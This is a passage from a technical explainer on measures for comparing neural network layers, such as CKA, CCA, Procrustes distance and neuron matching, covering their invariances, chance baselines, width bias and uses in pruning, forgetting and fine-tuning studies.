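Linear regression predicts each neuron in one layer from all the neurons in the other, and the score is the share of variance explained. The score depends on which layer is used to predict the other. In the worked example, layer A predicts layer B perfectly and scores 1, but layer B predicts only one of layer A's two neurons and scores 0.5. The score stays the same under any invertible linear map of the predicting layer, but only under rotation and uniform scaling of the predicted layer.

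Procrustes distance ignores only rotation. It rotates one layer's activations to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. If both layers are centred and rescaled to the same overall size, this distance shrinks as the sum of the singular values of the matrix of dot products between the two layers' neurons grows. The overlap in CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, so CKA gives even more weight to the largest shared directions.

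*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) placed Procrustes distance and CCA in one family of shape distances. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much the method evens out the sizes of each layer's principal components before rotating one layer to match the other. A setting of 1 leaves the sizes unchanged and gives a form of Procrustes distance. When the setting is 0, all the components become the same size, so the distance ignores every invertible linear map and equals the arccosine of the average canonical correlation.

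All shape distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning the distance between two networks is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Clustering methods rely on this rule, but older measures can violate it. Williams and colleagues measured dissimilarity as 1 minus an average correlation and found violations for about 10% of the pairs they sampled from a large collection of image networks. They also found violations for 14 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions when they used RSA based on Spearman's correlation.

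They also found that measures that ignore more differences between layers need more inputs to give a stable result, because a more flexible alignment can fit chance patterns in the sample. The width theorem describes the extreme case, where the alignment can fit anything.

### Matching individual neurons

Neuron matching ignores reordering but not rotation. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks from different random starting weights and paired their neurons by correlation. In the first layer, when neurons could share partners, each neuron's correlation with its best match ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Requiring a different partner for every neuron often made the weaker matches much worse, possibly because one network might use six neurons for faces where another uses five, leaving one neuron without a counterpart.

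*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) matches groups of neurons that span the same space, even if no individual neurons correspond. According to Kornblith and colleagues, the largest matching groups in intermediate layers were very small.

Differences in width cause a further problem, because a wide layer tends to look similar to everything if each neuron is paired with its best match. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates this with two uncorrelated layers of three neurons each and a six-neuron layer that contains matches for both. Each small layer gets a perfect score with the large one. The paper's alternative, soft matching, gives each layer a total weight of 1, split equally among its neurons, and all of that weight must be matched. Each small layer can then match only half of the large layer's weight, so the score is 0.5.

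Khosla and Williams found that individual neurons in deep layers match across networks better than chance, so rotation-invariant scores miss something the networks have in common. Klabunde and colleagues note that rotation also matters for word representations built so that each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark".

### The measures side by side

To compare the measures, suppose layer C has the same first neuron as layer A. Its second neuron has activations of 1, −1, −1 and 1, and is uncorrelated with both of layer A's neurons. The last three columns show the scores for layers A and C when the shared neuron's activations are multiplied by 1, 9 or 10 in both layers. All the measures here centre the activations first.

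| Measure | Changes it ignores | ×1 | ×9 | ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching (average correlation) | Reordering, rescaling of single neurons | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes (as a similarity) | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map of the predicting layer; rotation and uniform scaling of the other | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
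| PWCCA | Any invertible linear map of one layer; reordering and uniform scaling of the layer that supplies the weights | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| SVCCA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CCA (average correlation) | Any invertible linear map | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SVCCA jumps from 0.50 at ×9 to 1.00 at ×10 because the variance accounted for by the shared neuron rises from 98.8% to 99.01%. The shared neuron then passes the 99% threshold on its own, so SVCCA discards the neurons that differ.

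### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues ran several of these measures on the layer-matching test described earlier, using ten 10-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and leaving out the output layer. Guessing among the nine remaining layers would be right about 11% of the time.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
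| SVCCA (average squared correlation) | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA (average squared correlation) | 10.6% |
| SVCCA (average correlation) | 9.9% |
| CCA (average correlation) | 1.4% |

Differences in width may explain part of the gap. When all positions are placed side by side, the layers of these networks have between 64 and 16,384 columns, and a wider layer gives CCA more directions in which to find a correlation by chance.

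The results were quite different in transformers, whose layers all have the same width. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformers to translate English into German and compared their 12 sublayers on 75,804 tokens, taking the activations at four points within each sublayer. All the measures found the right sublayer far more often than the 8% expected from guessing. CCA with squared correlations found it 88% to 95% of the time and beat linear CKA at three of the four points.

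The exception came right after a step that multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. This step raised linear CKA's accuracy from 78.6% to 95.6% but left CCA's at 87.8%, because CCA ignores such rescaling. After the same step, CKA also revealed similarities between sublayers of the same type that CCA couldn't detect.

### No measure wins everywhere

These results date from 2019 and cover one kind of test. *ReSi*, the benchmark mentioned earlier, compares 24 measures on 14 architectures for images, language and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests compare scores with differences in the networks' outputs. Three check whether a measure can tell apart groups of networks trained differently, for example on true or random labels. The last checks whether a measure scores nearby layers in a network as more similar than distant ones.

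No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, the variant of neighbour overlap described earlier, did best for images, and Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. Measures based on CCA generally did worse than those based on alignment, neighbours or relations between inputs.

The benchmark's test of layer order partly agrees with the 2019 results. In its detailed image example, an 18-layer convolutional network, the correlation between how similar two layers scored and how close they were in the network was 0.87 for CKA and 0.11 for PWCCA. In BERT, a language transformer, it was 0.96 for CKA and 1.00 for PWCCA.

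Even uniform scaling is not always safe to ignore. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first rescale each layer to the same overall size. In one test, which measured how well they separated BERT models by how many of their training labels were random, the version without rescaling scored 0.86 and the one with it scored 0.49, where 1 is perfect. But rescaling helped on graphs in the test that compares similarity with differences in the networks' predictions. The correlation there was 0.63 with rescaling and −0.18 without.

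## What have layer comparisons revealed about how networks work?

Researchers have used similarity scores to look for layers that do little, to compare architectures and to track what training changes. A score can show that two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, but not why, or whether the network would still work without one of them. Researchers therefore often add another method, such as removing a layer or training a simple classifier on its activations.

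### Repeated layers and skip connections

Kornblith and colleagues built deeper versions of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but further repetition reduced it. In the version with eight repeats, CKA showed that more than half of the layers had nearly the same representation as the last one.

In the deepest network, the later layers added nothing that a linear classifier could use. The researchers found this by linear probing, which means training a linear classifier on each layer's activations and measuring how well it recognises the images. Accuracy rose with depth in the shallower networks but levelled off less than halfway through the deepest one. The test was needed because CKA gives little weight to small principal components, so it could have missed small changes that helped to separate the classes.

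The heatmap for a 62-layer residual network looked different. Each block of layers in such a network computes an update and adds it to the block's input through a skip connection. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern, in which activations recorded just after an addition resembled those after other additions, but activations inside the blocks did not. This is because the activations after each addition are a running total of the updates so far, so two totals share many terms. Activations inside a block are intermediate results in computing the next update.

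CKA scores are enough to show which layers resemble each other. Using them, Kornblith and colleagues found that the extra layers of a deeper network fit in between those of a shallower one. They also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, had similar early layers. Untrained networks resembled them much less.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

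A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring parts of an image, so a network needs many layers to connect distant parts. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and its attention layers can combine information from any of them, starting with the first layer. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues used CKA on about 10,000 images at a time to test whether the two designs lead to different representations.

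In the residual convolutional networks, the layers fell into distinct stages, and early layers had little in common with late ones. In the vision transformers, early and late layers remained highly similar. In a direct comparison, the lower half of the convolutional network resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's last layers did not closely resemble any layer of the convolutional network.

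To explain the difference in the early layers, Raghu and colleagues ranked the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in the transformer's first block by their average attention distance across the image. Groups of heads that attended only to nearby patches were the most similar to the early convolutional layers, and similarity fell steadily as the distance grew.

Researchers tested the role of skip connections by training transformers without them in one chosen block. The heatmap of similarity between layers then split in two at that block, with little similarity between the layers before and after it. Removing the skip connections from a middle block also reduced performance by 4%. The original heatmap had shown only that similarity was high throughout the network, while this intervention showed that the skip connections were responsible.

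Linear probes changed the interpretation of another result, in which CKA showed that a token in the transformer's final block was most similar to the image patch at its own position. The network had therefore preserved information about location, but a probe trained on one such token classified images poorly. This transformer uses a separate classification token to produce its answer. In a version trained to average all the tokens instead, location was less clear in each token, but a probe could classify images about as well from a single token as from all of them together.

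Differences between architectures can also hide a common solution. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. These networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry their activations forward. In one task, the network had to remember the last nonzero value, 1 or −1, on each of three inputs. SVCCA scores grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings.

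The researchers then looked for fixed points, which are states that a network stays in while its input doesn't change. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three stored values. The fixed points and the transitions between them were very similar across architectures, even though the SVCCA scores differed. In some cases, SVCCA scores were even higher between a trained and an untrained network of the same architecture than between two trained networks of different architectures.

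### Similar layers in language models

Transformer language models also have skip connections. If h is a token's vector when it enters a layer and g(h) is the layer's update, the layer outputs h + g(h). All the layers therefore use the same coordinates, so researchers can compare a token's vectors at two depths directly by measuring the angle between them. Unlike CKA, this comparison can change if one layer's vectors are rotated.

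If a layer's update is small, removing the layer gives the next one almost the same input. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues used this idea in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) to choose which layers to remove, or prune. For each block of n layers, they measured the angle between the last token's vector before and after the block, averaged over many texts, and removed the block with the smallest angle. In most of their models, which had 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, the deeper layers were the most alike, except for the final layer, which differed strongly from the rest.

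On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy until about half of their layers were removed, then dropped to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. These figures are for models that were briefly retrained after losing layers, a step the researchers call healing.

The pruned layers did matter for some tasks, however. Llama-2-70B got worse with any amount of pruning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Having to write long answers probably didn't cause the decline, because MMLU accuracy held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers are important for storing knowledge and the deeper ones for reasoning. The angles alone couldn't have shown this, since they don't depend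 on the model's task.

The angles also mattered less than expected for choosing which layers to remove. Gromov and colleagues tried removing the deepest layers, except the final one, without measuring similarity. The pruned models performed badly at first, but after healing they did nearly as well as models pruned with the similarity method.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tested CKA in a similar way on seven language models. They removed either the block of consecutive layers with the highest CKA or the block with the lowest, then measured perplexity without retraining. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Here are their results for blocks of three layers.

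| Model (number of layers) | Intact | Most similar block removed | Least similar block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M (24) | 34.7 | 80.0 (layers 9–11) | 1,486.3 (layers 3–5) |
| Pythia-1B (16) | 30.4 | 106.1 (layers 7–9) | 156.5 (layers 11–13) |
| Pythia-1.4B (24) | 26.1 | 69.3 (layers 19–21) | 1,813.6 (layers 1–3) |
| Pythia-2.8B (32) | 22.0 | 38.9 (layers 10–12) | 324.0 (layers 1–3) |
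| Pythia-6.9B (32) | 19.3 | 34.7 (layers 27–29) | 4,858.9 (layers 1–3) |
| OLMo-1B (16) | 24.4 | 124.0 (layers 10–12) | 1,866.0 (layers 1–3) |
| Amber-7B (32) | 11.0 | 32.1 (layers 27–29) | 25.7 (layers 8–10) |

In six of the seven models, removing similar layers did less damage than removing dissimilar ones. But even in the best case, perplexity rose by 77%, so the similar layers still contributed to performance. The difference in damage was very large only in models whose least similar block is near the start of the network. In Pythia-1B, where that block is elsewhere, the difference was small. Some of CKA's apparent success may therefore come from steering the choice away from the early layers.

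In Amber-7B, CKA incorrectly predicted which blocks of two, three and four layers could be removed with the least harm. Removing the most similar pair raised perplexity to 55.7, compared with 26.9 for the least similar pair.

Kim and Lim also measured how much one layer's update depends on another's. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, this is

δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h),

the difference between layer j's update with and without layer i's contribution. If δ is zero, the two layers work independently. Pairs with higher CKA tended to have a smaller δ relative to layer j's full update, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.66 in the seven models.

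Pairwise scores also miss effects that require three or more layers. Kim and Lim isolated the part of a layer's update that appears only when the layer acts together with the two before it. Deleting this part in Pythia-6.9B multiplied perplexity by 809, whereas a random change of the same size doubled it.

### When similar layers are hard to prune

Cosine similarity has the same weakness as uncentred CKA. If one coordinate is very large in both vectors, it can hide their differences in the other coordinates.

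*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. By cosine similarity, LLaDA's early layers were almost identical over stretches of more than 15 layers, while Llama's were clearly different from one another. Leaving out the single largest outlier removed much of the similarity in LLaDA but made little difference in Llama. LLaDA's layers were still more redundant than Llama's, and in pruning tests its early layers withstood heavier pruning than its similarity to ordinary language models would suggest.

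*Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) compared the layers of language models that received either text or speech. The same blocks had small angles for both kinds of input, which suggests that the pattern comes from the original language model. Fine-tuning made the layers in the pruned blocks more similar but didn't make the models more robust to pruning.

Newer pruning methods use more than the similarity of one pair of layers. *SimDiff* (2026) reports that removing layers chosen by cosine similarity alone can make a model collapse. Its method also measures how much each layer transforms its input, and it kept over 91% of LLaMA2-7B's performance at a pruning ratio of 25%. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) compares all pairs of layers and summarises how quickly similarity falls with the distance between them. Two models with the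 same summary value may still need different layers removed, because their pairwise similarities can differ.

### Which layers forget

When a network learns a second task, it often gets much worse at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They used CKA to compare each layer before and after the second task. The early layers barely changed, while the later ones changed a lot.

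A layer can change without reducing accuracy on the first task, so the researchers also tested the effect of intervening on layers directly. They froze the earliest layers during the second task, which had little effect on how well the network learned it. In another test, they trained the network normally on both tasks, then reset some layers to the weights they had after the first task. Resetting the last layers restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the same number of early ones, so the later layers were the main source of forgetting.

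Two common methods for reducing forgetting, penalising changes to weights and mixing in examples from the first task, also kept the later layers more stable. But Ramasesh and colleagues describe another method that prevents forgetting however much the later layers change, so a low CKA score is not by itself evidence of forgetting.

They also used a simplified model to show how forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks. Suppose that the second task changes only the weights of the output layer. Let g(x) be the activations of the layer before it, and let e(x′) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for a new input x′. A step of gradient descent with step size η changes the output for an old input x by

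Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) e(x′),

where Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of g(x) and g(x′), and the sum runs over the new inputs. These are the same dot products that fill a Gram matrix before centring. If they are all zero, the old outputs don't change, so there is no forgetting. If the two tasks are identical, the network simply gets more practice on the first one. Forgetting should therefore be worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, and the researchers found this in experiments too.

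Whether a network represents classes as similar depends on what it has already learned. A network that had first learned to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less when the second task involved objects than when it involved animals. But a network that had first learned two animals and two objects together forgot the object classes more than the animal classes when the second task involved objects. Ramasesh and colleagues explain that only the second network's initial training encouraged it to represent animals and objects differently.

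### Fine-tuning language models

Language models can also lose abilities when developers fine-tune them on a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

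To see whether the representations had also changed, they ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the original and fine-tuned models and compared the results using the local version of CKA, which counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, even though the two fine-tuned models were about equally good at the new task.

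This doesn't show that the change in representations caused the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the best predictor of forgetting in a small network trained on images of digits and clothing. The distance the activations moved explained only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new output probabilities, measured on the new task, explained 96%.

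They also trained the small network on labels chosen to keep this divergence as low as possible. Supervised fine-tuning then caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the difference doesn't come from supervised training itself. But rotating a layer's activations moves them without changing CKA, so this experiment doesn't show how well CKA would have predicted forgetting.

### Comparing individual features

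A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers use it because these features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Two separately trained autoencoders list their features in different orders, so comparing them raises the same matching problem as comparing neurons. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one list of features for two models.

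*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to compare language models before and after fine-tuning. Each feature received a score from 0 (only in the original model) to 1 (only in the fine-tuned model). After supervised fine-tuning, many features scored above 0.8 and a smaller but noticeable number scored near 0, which means the model had gained new features and lost old ones. After reinforcement learning, few features scored near 0 or 1.

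This agrees with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues and adds detail that a single similarity score can't provide, because researchers can examine each new or missing feature. But a crosscoder doesn't reproduce activations perfectly, so a feature that seems to be missing from one model may only be missing from the crosscoder's description of that model.

The paper also found more features near the two ends in Qwen2.5-7B than in Qwen3-4B-Base, and suggests that larger models develop more distinctive features during fine-tuning. But the two models also differ in generation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

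### Large gains with almost no change in CKA

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) followed three language models with 8 billion parameters each through two further stages of training. The first, mid-training, used about 27 billion tokens that included mathematics, code and science, and the second was reinforcement learning. At each stage, they gave the models the same 200 texts of each kind, averaged the activations over the tokens in each text, and computed linear CKA layer by layer.

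Mid-training changed the representations considerably, but the amount varied by model. On mathematics problems, CKA between the original and mid-trained versions fell to about 0.63 in the last layer of Granite-3.3 and to about 0.41 in a late layer of Nemotron-H. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the scores. The table gives the lowest CKA at any layer on mathematics problems and the share of correct solutions on a separate set of 200 problems.

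| Model | Lowest CKA before and after reinforcement learning | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

Two of the models improved by more than 21 percentage points while their CKA scores stayed above 0.999. Runwal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works within the representations that mid-training created. However, CKA measured how similarly the models processed existing texts, while the test depended on what they wrote, and small changes can add up over a long answer. For example, if a solution has 1,000 tokens and a single wrong one ruins it, raising the chance that each token is right from 99.9% to 99.95% would raise the share of correct solutions from 37% to 61%.

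Runwal and colleagues took these lowest scores from samples of only 100 texts, although the layers have thousands of coordinates. With so few inputs, ordinary CKA can be high even for unrelated layers. The small sample alone is unlikely to explain scores above 0.999, since the same method gave 0.41 for Nemotron-H after mid-training. But it may have made the changes from mid-training look smaller than they were.

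## How does width change a score when nothing learned has changed?

Widening two layers can raise the CKA between them for two purely statistical reasons. First, unrelated neurons correlate by chance when there are few inputs, and wide layers have more neurons that can do so. Second, a layer with few neurons gives a noisy estimate of how similar the inputs are to one another, so two narrow layers look less alike than two wide ones.

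### Chance agreement between unrelated neurons

Suppose two layers have nothing in common, so that across all possible inputs, any neuron in one has zero correlation with any neuron in the other. Across a sample of n inputs, the correlation is usually slightly above or below zero. These small correlations would cancel out in a plain average, but CKA squares them, so they add up.

Gröger and colleagues calculate the total for white layers, in which every neuron has a variance of 1 and no two neurons are correlated.

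1. Take one neuron from each layer. Their covariance across the n inputs is zero on average, but its square is 1/(n − 1) on average.
2. If the layers have widths d₁ and d₂, there are d₁d₂ such pairs of neurons.
3. The squared covariances therefore add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average.

This total is the numerator of CKA up to a constant factor, because the inner product of two Gram matrices is a sum of squares over all pairs of neurons.

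The denominator of CKA contains each layer's overlap with itself. For white layers with Gaussian activations, this is d(n + d)/(n − 1) on average, in the same units. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate score of two unrelated layers of equal width:

chance CKA ≈ d/(n + d).

For n inputs and two layers of d neurons each, the score is d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, the score is 0.09 for layers of 100 neurons, 0.50 for 1,000 neurons and 0.89 for 8,000 neurons. If the layers have different widths, d₁ and d₂, the score is the square root of the product of d₁/(n + d₁) and d₂/(n + d₂).

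*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tested this with random numbers. It compared a fixed layer of 1,024 neurons with layers of 10 to 250,000 neurons, using 1,024 inputs, and CKA rose steeply with the width of the second layer. The formula gives a CKA of 0.07 at 10 neurons and 0.71 at 250,000.

### Layers that share some structure

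Chance agreement also raises the score when the layers really are similar. Gröger and colleagues consider two white layers in which each neuron has a partly correlated counterpart in the other layer. Let s be the CKA that a researcher would get with unlimited inputs. Repeating the calculation above for these layers gives a score of about

(d + sn)/(d + n),

which is a weighted average of 1 and the true value s. As the layers get wider, the weight shifts towards 1.

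| Width of both layers | Unrelated, 1,000 inputs | True CKA of 0.25, 1,000 inputs | Unrelated, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

Greater width also makes real differences in similarity harder to see. With 1,000 inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 is easy to distinguish from a true CKA of 0 at a width of 100, but at a width of 8,000 their measured scores differ by only 0.03.

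Gröger and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs stays fixed, the score of two white layers approaches 1 as they get wider, whatever their true similarity. In a very wide white layer, all the inputs are almost equally far apart, so any two such layers have nearly the same dissimilarity matrix.

Xiong and colleagues point out that CKA can behave differently depending on whether the number of inputs, n, or the number of neurons, d, goes to infinity first. The formula for unrelated layers, for example, approaches 1 if d grows while n stays fixed, approaches 0 if n grows while d stays fixed, and stays at 0.50 if the two are equal and grow together.

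### Why effective dimension matters

Real layers are rarely white, since some directions vary far more than others. The chance baseline is the average CKA over all the ways of re-pairing the inputs of one layer with those of the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for this baseline that holds however the activations are distributed, and credits it to earlier work on the RV coefficient.

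Let K and L be the centred Gram matrices of the two layers, and let T₁ and T₂ be the sums of their diagonal entries. Re-pairing the inputs shuffles the rows and columns of L in the same order.

1. A diagonal entry of L can move only to another diagonal position, so each diagonal position holds T₂/n on average.
2. Every row of a centred Gram matrix sums to zero, so the off-diagonal entries of L add up to −T₂. There are n(n − 1) of them, so each off-diagonal position holds −T₂/(n(n − 1)) on average.
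3. The diagonal entries of K add up to T₁ and its off-diagonal entries to −T₁. The average overlap is therefore T₁T₂/n + T₁T₂/(n(n − 1)), which simplifies to T₁T₂/(n − 1).
4. Shuffling doesn't change the denominator of CKA, which is √(Σ K(i, j)²) × √(Σ L(i, j)²). T₁ is the sum of K's eigenvalues and Σ K(i, j)² is the sum of their squares, so T₁²/Σ K(i, j)² is the participation ratio of the first layer, PR₁. The same goes for L and PR₂.

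This gives

average CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂)/(n − 1).

In the example with the cat, dog, car and truck, the effective dimension is 2 for layer A and 1 for layer B, so the baseline is √2/3, or 0.47. We can check this by listing the three ways layer B's neuron can split the four inputs into two pairs. Putting the cat with the dog matches layer A's first neuron, and putting the cat with the car matches its second. Both score 0.71. Putting the cat with the truck matches neither and scores 0. The average is 0.47, and two-thirds of random re-pairings score as high as the real pairing.

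Width affects this baseline only through the effective dimension. Duplicating every neuron in a layer leaves its participation ratio unchanged, and so the baseline stays the same. With 1,000 inputs, two layers of 8,000 neurons that each have an effective dimension of 20 have a baseline of 0.02, compared with 0.89 for white Gaussian layers of the same width. In white layers, every new neuron adds a new direction. With n inputs and d neurons, their participation ratio is about nd/(n + d), which gives the earlier formula.

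With only 100 inputs, two white layers of 4,096 neurons would score about 0.98 by chance. Runwal and colleagues found a score of 0.41 for Nemotron-H with 100 texts, so at least one of the two representations they compared was far from white.

Wider layers often have a higher effective dimension. Gröger and colleagues compared pretrained vision transformers of different widths on 1,024 images, pairing only models from the same family. The upper end of the chance scores rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

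CCA is different because it gives every direction equal weight. After random re-pairing, the squared correlation between any two principal components is 1/(n − 1) on average. Adding these up over all d₁d₂ pairs and dividing by the width of the narrower layer gives a baseline of

(width of the wider layer)/(n − 1)

for the average squared correlation, as long as both widths are below n and every direction varies at least slightly. With 1,000 inputs, two layers of 500 neurons and an effective dimension of 20 have a baseline of 0.02 for CKA and 0.50 for CCA.

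### Neighbour overlap and RSA

Neighbour overlap has a baseline that doesn't depend on width or effective dimension. After random re-pairing, an input's k neighbours in the second layer are a random choice from the other n − 1 inputs, so each of its k neighbours in the first layer has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in the second. The average overlap, as a fraction of k, is also k/(n − 1), because every list has exactly k entries however many neurons are used to compute the distances.

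With 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, the baseline is 0.01. It falls as the number of inputs grows, from 0.08 with 123 inputs to 0.001 with 10,000, so scores from test sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

The baseline of RSA is exactly zero. Randomly re-pairing the inputs moves each distance to a random off-diagonal position, so every position holds, on average, the overall mean distance, which Pearson's correlation subtracts. In the four-input example, the three possible splits give correlations of 0.50, 0.50 and −1, which average to zero. The same argument applies to Spearman's correlation, with ranks in place of distances.

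CKA has a positive baseline because, unlike RSA, it includes the diagonal, where even unrelated layers agree.

### Simulations with unrelated layers

Gröger and colleagues tested these baselines by generating pairs of unrelated random layers, with widths from 128 to 2,048 and sample sizes from 128 to 4,096. By the formula for white layers, chance CKA should range from 0.03 for the narrowest layers with the most samples to 0.94 for the widest layers with the fewest.

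| Measure | Score of unrelated layers as width grows |
|---|---|
| CKA (linear and RBF) | Rises steadily |
| Procrustes (as a similarity) | Rises |
| CCA (average correlation) | Rises until d is about n, then falls |
| PWCCA | Rises, then levels off near its maximum once d passes n |
| SVCCA | Hardly changes |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 10) | Stays close to k/(n − 1) |
| RSA | Stays near zero |

Once a layer is wider than the number of inputs, n, at most n − 1 correlations can differ from zero, so averaging over all d directions lowers the CCA score. This fall doesn't make CCA more reliable, because by the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues it still can't distinguish one pair of such layers from another.

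SVCCA's result depends on the rule for selecting components. Gröger and colleagues kept a small, fixed number, so widening the layer gave SVCCA no extra directions to match. The usual rule, which keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance, would instead keep almost every component of a white layer.

The pattern was much the same when the researchers replaced the Gaussian activations with distributions that produce more extreme values. In another test, they gave both layers a shared signal and added noise until the signal was no longer detectable, but the uncorrected scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6.

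### A misleading comparison with the brain

Chance agreement is especially misleading when a researcher compares one representation with several layers of different widths, because the score expected by chance changes from layer to layer. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of people viewing 720 images, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, with 1,854 images.

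Plain CKA with the brain recordings increased from earlier to later layers in both networks, and shuffling the brain data so that each response went with the wrong image did not remove the increase. The increase therefore does not by itself show that later layers process images more like the brain does. For fMRI, the correct pairing scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one. For MEG, the two scores were equal, so the MEG comparison gave no evidence that the network and the brain responded alike to particular images.

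### Too few neurons

Narrow layers can also score too low. If two layers each take d neurons at random from the same huge population, they draw on the same features, so they should look more alike as d grows.

Let S be the average of the individual neurons' centred Gram matrices over the whole population. Dividing a layer's centred Gram matrix by its width d gives a noisy estimate of S, because the layer's d neurons are only a sample of the population.

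1. The two layers contain different neurons, so their noise is independent. In the overlap between the layers, it cancels out on average and leaves Σ S(i, j)².
2. In a layer's overlap with itself, the noise is multiplied by itself, so it doesn't cancel. If the squared entries of the noise from a single neuron add up to N, averaging over d neurons reduces this to N/d.
3. Each layer's overlap with itself is therefore Σ S(i, j)² + N/d.

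Dividing the first quantity by the third gives

CKA ≈ 1/(1 + c/d),

where c is N/Σ S(i, j)², the ratio of single-neuron noise to shared signal. If c is 50, two layers of 50 neurons score 0.50, two layers of 500 score 0.91 and two layers of 5,000 score 0.99. Nothing about the features has changed between these cases.

Xiong and colleagues trace this bias to neurons paired with themselves, just as chance agreement comes from inputs paired with themselves. A neuron always matches itself perfectly, which inflates each layer's overlap with itself. These overlaps are in the denominator of CKA, so the score is too low.

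The ratio c also depends on effective dimension. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show that if all neurons in the population have the same variance, c is γ − 1, where γ is the participation ratio of the whole population. If every neuron carries the same signal, γ is 1 and c is 0, so a single neuron is enough. If the population has 51 equally strong directions, γ is 51 and c is 50.

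Their formula also covers populations that are only partly similar. The measured score is the true CKA multiplied by

1/√[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/d₁) × (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/d₂)].

This factor doesn't depend on how similar the populations are. If the true CKA is 0.60 and γ is 51 for both populations, the measured score is about 0.30 with 50 neurons per layer and 0.55 with 500. Chun and colleagues derived the factor for debiased CKA, but plain CKA gives nearly the same values when there are many inputs.

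Simulations with a true CKA of 1 confirmed the effect. With 300 equally strong directions and 200 neurons per layer, the formula gives 0.40. Another test used recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys, comparing two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of the same animal. The true similarity should be 1 on average, but both plain and debiased CKA were well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes.

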